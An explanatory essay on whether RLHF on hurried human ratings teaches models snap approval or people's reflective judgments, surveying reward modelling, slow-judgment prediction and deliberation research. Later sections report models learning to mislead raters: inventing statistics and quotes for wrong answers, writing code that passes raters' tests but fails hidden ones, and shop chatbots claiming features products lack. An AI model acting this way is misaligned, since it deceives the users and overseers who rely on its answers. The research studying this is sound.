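# How quick human ratings could teach an AI what people would endorse on reflection

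## What quick ratings record and what reflection would add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, but people can say which of two results is better. ChatGPT made the method famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a usable one. AI systems now supply part of the feedback, though leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

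Raters mostly work fast, often without checking facts or hearing objections to an answer. A model trained on their ratings might learn to please people in a hurry, or it might learn to aim for what the same people would approve after careful thought, even where their ratings didn't reflect it. Which is more likely depends on what the ratings contain and how each stage of training uses them.

### How ratings become training

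A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

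Developers first train the base model on well-written replies until it answers questions reliably. Then the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater chooses between them. The rater often uses a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a choice between A and B before training. The rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, and both may be wrong.

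A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It is usually a language model with its output replaced by a single number, a score for the answer. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit raters' choices. The formula assumes that every answer has some underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with noise.

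In the last stage, the policy (the model that produces the answers) writes replies to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No human needs to read these replies. Whatever the reward model has learned from the raters, including mistakes, shapes the policy across far more replies than the raters saw.

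### How quick a rating is

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual raters, timed 21 people on 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. The median judgment took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness, excluding long pauses. Explaining a judgment aloud afterwards took roughly five times as long as making it. People take longer on harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds.

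Commercial raters may have more time than that, but also more to do. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater for Google's Gemini models says her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more.

A *snap judgment* here means a rating that someone gives in seconds or a few minutes, without research, discussion or knowledge of the consequences. A *reflective verdict* is the judgment the same person would give with more time and knowledge of the relevant facts and the strongest objections.

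Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to store homemade garlic oil. Answer A is warm and confident, and says the oil will keep for a month on the counter and improve with time. Answer B is duller, and recommends refrigerating the oil and throwing it out after a few days. A rater who has never thought about garlic oil may well pick A. But raw garlic under oil at room temperature can grow the bacterium that causes botulism, and a rater with the same values who knew this would pick B. This is a *conflict case*, where the snap judgment and the reflective verdict disagree.

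Raters do make mistakes of this kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write in an assertive or cautious tone, and checked a subset of the results themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors generally, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' check found fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, though some of that may be because good answers also sound confident. The researchers who did the "expert" check also held the hypothesis being tested.

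### What "on reflection" can mean

At least four things go by this name, and they can give different verdicts.

The most minimal form of reflection is more time with the same material. This helps with carelessness but not with ignorance. The garlic rater could reread answer A for an hour and still not know enough to judge it. Extra time doesn't guarantee a good judgment even when everything the rater needs is on the page. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

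More facts would settle the garlic case, but they would not help a rater who knows everything relevant and has overlooked an argument. For example, a rater might approve of an answer that advises a white lie to spare a friend's feelings, then change their mind on hearing the objection that the friend will make plans based on the lie, even if the objection contains no new facts.

The fourth meaning is an idealised process. Philosophers imagine a person with full information, no biases and consistent views, and ask what that person would endorse. This is the most demanding version and the least definite. Someone who reads the case for strict honesty before the case for kindness may reach a different view from someone who reads them in the other order, and it is hard to say which order is ideal. If the idealisation goes far enough, the imagined person may also have little in common with the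 real one.

The definition of a reflective verdict above covers the first three meanings but not the fourth. Experiments usually cover less than that. Some vary only the time allowed, while others add an expert or a list of objections, and a result about one of these may not apply to the others.

### One equation and two targets

A simple model separates what a rating contains:

**rating = reflective verdict + shared bias + independent noise**

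or r = v + b + e for short. Shared bias is error that most raters make in the same direction. Independent noise is error that differs from rater to rater and averages out to zero.

The noise is large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but random choices would have matched about half the time. Some ratings may not reflect any real judgement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that a rater with no opinion about two greetings may pick one only because the task requires a choice, and that a rater facing a mixed answer may judge it on whichever feature stands out. It also lists time pressure, which pushes raters towards superficial features. Whether this adds to e or to b depends on whether raters fall back on the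 same features, such as length, polish and confidence, which everyone can see.

The clearest case of shared bias comes from robotics. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand trying to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked like grasping in the images. A thousand more raters viewing the same images would have made the same mistake. In language modelling, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model tested favoured direct wrong answers over wrong answers that admitted doubt. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. This shows that the error is common in reward models, but not that hurried raters caused it.

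A model that fits the ratings perfectly, in the sense of minimizing squared error, predicts the average rating each answer would receive. The noise cancels in that average, since a hundred independent raters cut its typical size to a tenth, and v + b remains. The model learns only this sum, and the ratings can't be used to separate the two terms, because raising v and lowering b by the same amount would leave every rating unchanged.

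Suppose that in the garlic oil example, answer A deserves a rating of 2 but its confident tone adds 4, while answer B deserves 5 and gains nothing from its tone. The average ratings are then 6 for A and 5 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would pick A about 73% of the time, though on reflection they would pick it about 5% of the time. A majority of a hundred such raters would almost certainly pick A, and adding more raters would make that wrong result even more likely.

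Two learned goals are therefore possible. A model with the *snap target* aims at v + b, what raters approve at the moment of rating. A model with the *reflective target* aims at v alone. Where b is zero the two are the same number, so ratings of such cases fit both targets equally well and no quantity of them can show which one the model has acquired. Where b is not zero the ratings do discriminate, but against reflection: a reward model that held to v would mispredict the raters, and training would count that as an error to correct. (A bias that lifts both answers in a pair equally drops out, because only the difference in scores matters.)

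The equation simplifies in two ways. People may still disagree after reflection, and if v is their average verdict, then e counts their remaining differences as mistakes. Casper and colleagues criticize current methods for treating disagreement this way, noting that agreement among raters, and between raters and researchers, ranges from 63% to 77%. Choices between answers also lose information that numerical ratings would keep. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer is worth 1, and raters always recognize this. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. The second kind has the higher average rating, but the first wins most of the comparisons.

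### Where the two targets sit among possible goals

A trained model could also end up with neither target. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists six kinds of goal that a highly capable future system might acquire. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely each kind was to feature prominently in the system's behaviour. Their probabilities can add up to more than 100% because several goals can feature at once.

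| Candidate goal | What it would mean | Three forecasters' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The model follows the text that sets out its goals | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| Developers' intentions | It follows what they meant where the text departs from it | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| Unintended version of either | Parts of these stick, or stick in a distorted form | 70%, 40%, 50% |
| Reward | It does whatever would score well in training | 50%, 5%, 20% |
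| Proxies and generally useful goals | It pursues things that went along with reward, or that help with most aims, such as resources | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Other | Goals absorbed from pretraining text, moral reasoning and anything else | 50%, 90%, 50% |

The snap target fits best in the forecast's reward row, but the reflective target has no row of its own. It could fall under the developers' intentions, if they want it, or under "other", which includes the pretraining prior, the tendency to learn some goals more readily than others. An appendix describes something close to it, "hypothetical approval", meaning whether someone would have approved of an action had they known the situation. The forecast is for an imagined system that learns mostly from automated scoring of technical work, so its percentages do not transfer to a chatbot trained on human ratings. The percentages also differ between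 three people who work together, and that spread is a fair indication of how uncertain they are.

One argument in the forecast does apply here. If a model aims at anything other than reward, it will sometimes lose reward in training as a result, and training will gradually remove the other aim. Kokotajlo also gives the reply that such moments may be rare and training is finite. For the two targets, those moments are the conflict cases, so the outcome depends heavily on how common these cases are in the training data and how large b is in them.

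### What each route would change

Researchers have proposed four ways to teach a model what people would endorse on reflection. The first leaves the ratings unchanged and relies on pretraining to make considered values, v, easier for the model to learn than a mixture of those values and human errors. The second averages over many raters, which removes e but not b. The third uses better-equipped raters, either experts or people who can see AI-written critiques and evidence. This should shrink b, provided the help does not add a bias of its own. The fourth uses written principles to change the question. "Does this answer contain unsafe advice?" has a different v, b and e from "Which answer do you like better?"

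### Three tests

Evidence for any of these routes can come from three stages of the pipeline, and success at one stage is easy to mistake for success at the next.

The *label test* checks whether the ratings match reflective verdicts. For the garlic pair, it compares people's quick choices with the choices people make after looking the matter up. The *prediction test* checks whether a model trained on the ratings predicts reflective verdicts on new cases, such as an unrated pair of answers about home canning. The *behaviour test* checks whether the trained policy follows reflective verdicts in conflict cases, where a pleasing but wrong answer is available.

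A reward model trained on good labels can still predict badly, because many scoring rules can fit the same data. If well-informed raters always chose the safe storage advice, and that advice was also longer, the model could learn to give longer answers higher scores. Casper and colleagues count this among the problems that better data cannot fully fix. They also point out a flaw in the usual way of checking reward models, which is to train a policy and ask people whether they approve of its answers. The bias in the original ratings then affects the check as well. Testing whether a reward model predicts people's reflective verdicts requires collecting those verdicts separately.

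Good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour either. A reward model may be right about nearly every answer in a test, but reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers and so tends to find those the model wrongly scores high. Without a penalty for drifting from their original behaviour, language models trained this way often learn to write nonsense that scores well. A model can also learn the wrong behaviour when every reward is correct. Kokotajlo describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it and headed for the corner.

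Failing the label test does not settle the later two tests. The pretraining route depends on this, because the labels contain b and the hope is that the model learns v anyway. That hope needs evidence from conflict cases, including the less obvious ones. The forecast also allows for "if-else" compromises, in which a model pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Its three forecasters put the chance of some such pattern at 80% or 90%. For example, a policy could reject leaving garlic oil on the counter, where the danger is well documented, and still give the confident wrong answer where the error is harder to see.

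## An experiment that used fast judgments to predict slow ones

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a machine that estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later restatement, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines the value of an action as the extent to which the operator would consider it good "upon reflection".

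Christiano preferred guiding a machine by its overseer's approval to giving it a goal, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. A machine guided by approval would accept correction whenever its overseer would want it to. But the overseer's judgment limits the machine. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano also worried about how long the imagined reflection should last. Very long reflection might change what a person cares about, so a few hours at a desk seemed a safer standard.

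Nobody can spend hours on every decision a machine makes, so Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* proposes having a powerful prediction algorithm stand in for the person. The person deliberates for a few days on a random 1% of questions, and the algorithm learns from those answers. For the other 99%, it predicts what the person would have said after deliberating.

The essay also defines "considered judgment" precisely. Suppose that while you work on a question, you can use a function J to look up an answer to any other question instantly. To find out whether white can win a game of chess, for example, you could look up the answer for every position one move ahead. Call the improved set of answers you reach this way R[J]. If J = R[J], further reflection changes none of the answers, and J is your considered judgment.

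Christiano points out that almost all randomly generated questions are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that matters. The remedy is to train it on the kinds of questions people will ask it. With ratings, the questions that matter are the conflict cases. Christiano also doubts that the process would give reasonable answers if the person had only a few seconds for each question instead of a few days.

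### From the proposal to an experiment

The predictor needs examples of slow judgment, but a single one could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, a research organisation that worked on the problem with Oxford researchers. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans starts from Christiano's machine and suggests collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then using both to predict the slow ones. Evans expected that training only on signals that are easy to collect, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, would work at first because they correlate with slow judgments, but that the results would eventually diverge from those judgments.

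Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict people's slow judgments from fast ones in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), using about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, participants answered estimation questions without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the other, they judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The correct answers for this task came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

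Participants gave each answer as a probability. On an estimation question, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 seconds to reach the slow judgment. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could finish early, so they reached the slow judgment after at most four and a quarter minutes on estimation questions and eight minutes on political claims. The estimation task gave them only more time, while the political task also gave them facts. Neither task showed them objections to their first answer.

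The learning algorithm had to predict a particular person's slow judgment, whether or not that judgment was right. The researchers scored it by mean squared error. If it predicted 50% and the person's slow judgment was 90%, the squared error on that item was 0.4² = 0.16.

Every fast judgment in the data came with a slow one, so the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the learner to make them scarce. Under "heavy" masking, they removed the medium and slow judgments from 90% of the person-question pairs and only the slow judgment from another 7%. That left slow judgments for 3% of pairs, fewer than 200 for estimation and about 80 for politics. "Light" masking left slow judgments for 10% of pairs. For each slow judgment in the test, the researchers also removed the same person's medium judgment of that question, and 80% of the time the fast one too, so the learner usually had to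 work from what other people had said.

### How well the predictions worked

The best simple method was a form of linear regression. It pooled everyone's judgments of a question and estimated how they changed with time. If early answers leaned towards "true", for example, it could predict that later answers would lean further that way. It didn't use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering.

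| Method | Error on estimation | Error on political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression, all slow judgments available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Regression, light masking | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Regression, heavy masking | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average response to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

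The square root of each error gives the rough size of a typical miss. On estimation questions, always guessing 50% missed by about 37 percentage points. The regression missed by 31 with all the slow judgments and by 34 with 97% of them masked. In squared error, it kept about 60% of its advantage over always guessing 50%. On political claims it kept about 70% of a much smaller advantage, since its typical miss was 35 or 36 points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

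This modestly supports the idea that a learner gets more from a few slow judgments when it also has many fast ones. The comparison includes no learner that had only the few slow judgments, so it is hard to say how much the fast ones contributed. Evans's pilot study, with 500 questions per task, came closer to testing this. It held the total cost of human work fixed and varied how people spent their time. Learners did better with a mixture of quick and slower judgments than with mostly the quickest, so some slower work was worth the cost.

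The last two rows of the table come from imaginary learners that already know the correct answers. The first predicted that everyone would reach the correct answer with full confidence. It did worse than always guessing 50%, because people often stayed unsure or wrong even after using all their time. The second allowed for how people usually respond to true and false statements. Its error on political claims was 0.112, lower than the regression's error with every slow judgment. Evans and colleagues concluded that a strong language model able to work out the facts could improve the predictions. Current models can do this far more often than models in 2018, which rarely could.

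But the experiment's slow judgments fall short of reflective verdicts. Someone with eight minutes and a search engine may fail to reject a false political claim that they would reject if they had all the relevant facts. PolitiFact's ruling may come closer to a reflective verdict, and the researchers note that it is itself an especially slow judgment by an expert, but they did not try to predict it as one.

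### Why the dataset fell short

The researchers wrote that their dataset had "serious limitations" and was unlikely to be a good testing ground for the problem. The most relevant limitation here is that fast and slow judgments were too similar. People often began at 50% and became more confident as they worked, and confident first answers were less likely to change. In any later period of the pilot, participants crossed from one side of 50% to the other in only 5% to 13% of cases.

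So the study contained few conflict cases. A participant who starts undecided and later makes up their mind is different from a rater who confidently picks the dangerous garlic oil answer. In the earlier equation's terms, the fast judgments contained plenty of noise and hesitation but little shared bias, and a method that can handle noise may be useless against bias. Some questions did mislead most people, but the published results do not show separately how well the learner predicted judgments on those questions.

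Extra time did not always improve people's judgments. In the pilot, the average of the quickest judgments was right on 59% of estimation questions, and the average of the slowest was right on 79%. For political claims, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but squared error also tended to rise with time because participants' confidence grew more than their accuracy justified.

The study also could not exploit differences between people. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on a given task, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. Neural networks designed to learn about individual people and questions did hardly better than guessing 50%. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from their wording which ones people find hard. The best method therefore had no information about a question that nobody had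 answered. Since the same questions could appear in both training and test data, the study does not pass the prediction test, which requires predictions about new cases.

Even with a better dataset, the design would differ from ordinary RLHF in two ways. First, the learner always had some slow judgments, which showed it how answers change when people have more time, while a reward model trained only on snap judgments has no such examples. Second, the questions were factual, so participants were trying to find an answer that existed independently of them. The researchers started a third task, in which scientists rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own research, but too few volunteers took part. Evans says in his slides that such judgments, which depend on preferences, were the ultimate interest.

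### Later tests with language models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2018 design with language models or with questions of value. Ought has discontinued the app it built for collecting the data. The nearest later work examines whether language models can imitate how people's opinions change in a deliberative poll. In these polls, organisers survey a representative group, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often change substantially between the two surveys, and that participants learn facts.

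*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. The study gave five language models the voters' demographic details and asked the models to answer as those people, before and after reading a balanced policy briefing. On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile on an 11-point scale, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. Simulated voters from three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those from DeepSeek V3 barely changed.

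Wali and Tayyab also ran the test with Wikipedia articles about subjects such as pasta and chess instead of the briefing. The voters simulated by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in real voters after deliberation. Political arguments therefore did not cause the shift. The comparison is slightly uneven because the real voters also took part in structured discussion, while the models only read a text.

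Newer models have the same problem. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built simulated citizens from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulations matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. In separate debates between invented citizens, 35% to 50% of the participants changed sides over three rounds. But in five of the six models tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each participant could see only its own earlier remarks. The models could produce a respectful debate, with reasons on both sides, in which the exchange had little effect on the outcome.

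Neither study trained a model on fast judgments, so neither contradicts the 2018 result. But they suggest that language models cannot yet reliably predict, from a description of a person, what that person would conclude after deliberating. A direct test would need the same people's judgments before and after reflection. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses such data from 500 online discussions, in which 1,974 people answered a logic puzzle before and after discussing it. However, the puzzle has a correct answer, and the study's comparison on an ethical question involved only 20 people.

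Another option is to collect people's reflections directly instead of predicting them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help people work out what they want from an AI system. It draws on the view that people facing a new situation often form their preferences only as they reflect. If so, a quick rating may contain no information about the rater's reflective judgment, because the rater hasn't formed it yet.

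### How far reflection changes moral judgments

If people's moral judgments stayed the same however long they thought, their quick judgments would already match their reflective ones. Psychologists have mostly used trolley problems to test whether this is true. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

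Corral and Rutchick (2024) separated the effects of time and arguments. In two experiments with about 2,000 people in total, some participants rated the action immediately, and others waited two minutes first. The wait alone made no detectable difference in either version. Other participants read nine arguments against the usual view and marked those they were considering. They rated diverting the trolley as less permissible than people who had read no arguments did. The change was largest among participants who read the arguments and then waited two minutes, so time seems to have helped once people had something new to think about. In the second experiment, this group gave diverting the trolley an average of 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who answered straight after reading.

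Two earlier experiments in the same paper varied the kind of argument participants saw. Eight arguments for diverting the trolley, the usual view, did not change approval of it. Four arguments on each side lowered approval about as much as eight arguments against. Corral and Rutchick suggest that people already think of supporting reasons and overlook opposing ones. Consistent with this, participants who saw both kinds marked more of the supporting arguments.

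Judgments of the footbridge case were harder to change, and opposing arguments did so reliably in only one of the four experiments. Corral and Rutchick think this is because the case provokes a stronger intuition, though they did not vary the strength of the intuition directly. The effects on the switch case were also fairly small, and asking participants to mark objections just before they gave a rating may have hinted at the expected answer. Two minutes is also a short wait, and several days might have a larger effect.

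Other research also finds that more time alone rarely changes people's answers. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) argues that the evidence does not support a sharp split between quick intuition and slow deliberation. Many psychologists have described the two as producing different answers, so that accepting one death to prevent five, for example, requires deliberation to override an intuition against harm. In the most telling experiments, participants answer once under time pressure, often while also memorising something, and then again with as much time as they like. Those who end with the answer thought to require deliberation have usually given it the first time as well. This holds for logic puzzles, moral dilemmas and choices about sharing money. Only a few people change their answers after deliberating.

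De Neys also cites one of the largest studies of reasoning errors. Restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, so most of the correct answers remained. A defender of the older view can reply that participants still deliberated a little despite the restriction. De Neys accepts that no experiment can rule this out, because nobody has established how long deliberation takes. Raters in RLHF usually have more time than these participants had for their first answers, so their quick judgments may already include some deliberation.

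This is partly encouraging for training on quick ratings. Raters who already have the facts and arguments they need will often make the same judgment quickly as they would later. But if their first answer is wrong, more time with the same material will seldom correct it. These experiments gave people more time but no new information, so they did not measure how often a missing fact or objection would change a rater's mind.

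An average judgment can also stay stable while the concerns behind it change. In three experiments, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that asking people to think about their reasons did not measurably change their overall preference for the greater good over rules against harm. But it did increase their concern for moral norms, as measured by a statistical model that separates this concern from concern for consequences and from a general preference for doing nothing.

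Deliberation does not always move judgments in the same direction either. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave a trolley problem to 119 female students in Japan. Support for sacrificing one person to save several was 52.9% when they answered intuitively, 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion. The older theory predicts that deliberation increases support. The sample is small, and social pressure as well as the arguments may have swayed students in the discussion. Still, a model could not safely predict reflective moral ratings by applying the same correction to every quick one, such as giving more weight to consequences. It would have to learn which way reflection moves people on each kind of question.

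## What happened when models were trained on hurried or immediate ratings

The studies described so far only predicted people's judgments. Other researchers have trained models on quick or immediate ratings and then examined what the models did, which is closer to the behaviour test. Most used tasks with known right answers, where a conflict case is a wrong answer that raters approve.

### Passing a three-minute check

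In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, a model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

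For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public ask questions and compare two models' answers. The other was trained on ratings that people gave, with no time limit, to arguments like those the model would write. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers used a simulated rater instead. It approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly run two or three simple tests on each program. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of real raters, close to the correlation of 0.63 among real raters.

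New people then judged answers the models had given before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
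|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from how the model presented its wrong answers. In the second row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

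The models' answers became harder to judge after training, and the raters did not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes for both the trained and untrained models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started in support of one answer and ended in support of the other. Afterwards, they consistently supported its wrong answer, often with invented statistics or quotations that raters found convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

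These answers exploited weaknesses that were also present in people who had supplied none of the ratings, so they were harder to spot than high-scoring nonsense, which people recognize at once. In terms of the earlier equation, the policy had learned to exploit shared bias.

### What the accurate reward isolates

Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models for correctness, rewarding the reading model for choosing the right answer and the programming model for passing all the tests. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the original training.

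In this control, the same reinforcement learning procedure used an accurate reward and did much less harm, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain why the models became misleading. The accurate reward also made the models more correct, which shows that they had not reached the limit of their ability. The flawed reward led them to become more persuasive instead.

The programming comparison is easier to interpret because its only change was to replace two tests with the full set. In the reading task, the accurate reward did not depend on the argument, so the model was not rewarded for arguing well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered that they were unsure. Part of the difference may therefore come from removing the reward for persuasion. A reward based on accurate judgments of the arguments might have had a different effect, but the study did not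 include one.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Wen and colleagues replaced the rater with an answer key, which is impossible for most of what people ask a chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept the rater and changed what the rater knew. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main setting is an online shop, and the training data came from this procedure:

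1. A customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. In the hindsight version only, a "world model" simulates the outcome, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
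4. The customer compares visits to two such shops and says which was more satisfactory. Training then makes the chatbot behave more like the preferred one.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model in this stage, with no human participants. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. To check the simulated customer, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten. However, ten is a small sample, and a majority vote hides any disagreement.

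The researchers measured real benefit separately from satisfaction. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

In simulation, one model trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real benefit averaged −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. The same model trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a real benefit of 0.18.

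In the final evaluation, 200 people each shopped with one of two trained chatbots and rated it on a five-point scale right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
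|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings therefore failed the label test here, and the chatbot trained on simulated immediate ratings failed the behaviour test. The second rating is a reflective verdict only in the limited sense that the same person judges again after learning one relevant fact.

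Liang and colleagues attribute the result to what the chatbot can influence. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. It cannot change a simulated outcome if the world model's input excludes the conversation. The simulation does not have to be very accurate, since real benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model also served as the world model.

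But training with hindsight only corrects errors that the outcome reveals. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 as the only suitable option and didn't mention another at $770 that also had them. The customer would find that the dishwasher had adjustable racks and be satisfied, without learning that a cheaper one had them too.

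The training also had a modest effect outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50. This suggests that better-informed ratings taught the model something about truthfulness in general, though a small difference on one set of tests is limited evidence.

### Using comparisons to repair examples

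A developer who has only hurried raters might still use their ratings better. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) gave online workers one to two minutes to write an example answer to an instruction, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. The workers could not look anything up.

The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 of these examples, then used the comparisons in two different ways. The usual way was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The alternative, iterative label refinement, used them to edit the examples:

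1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the instructions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask workers to compare each new answer with the existing example, and replace the example if they prefer the new answer. A cap limits how many change in each round.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

The second step works because a model trained on poor examples often writes better answers than the examples. One worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. The model proposed a correct explanation, and another worker chose it. The model's knowledge must have come from pretraining, which gives some support to the argument that pretraining can help a model answer correctly despite mistakes by the people who train it.

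After two rounds, refinement had improved the model more than DPO had. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. A weak penalty lets the model learn the raters' errors along with their good judgments, while a strong one keeps it from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes in its first examples. Refinement avoids this problem because each round starts again from the pretrained model. A bad comparison adds only one bad example among many, and the model isn't trained to keep raising a flawed score.

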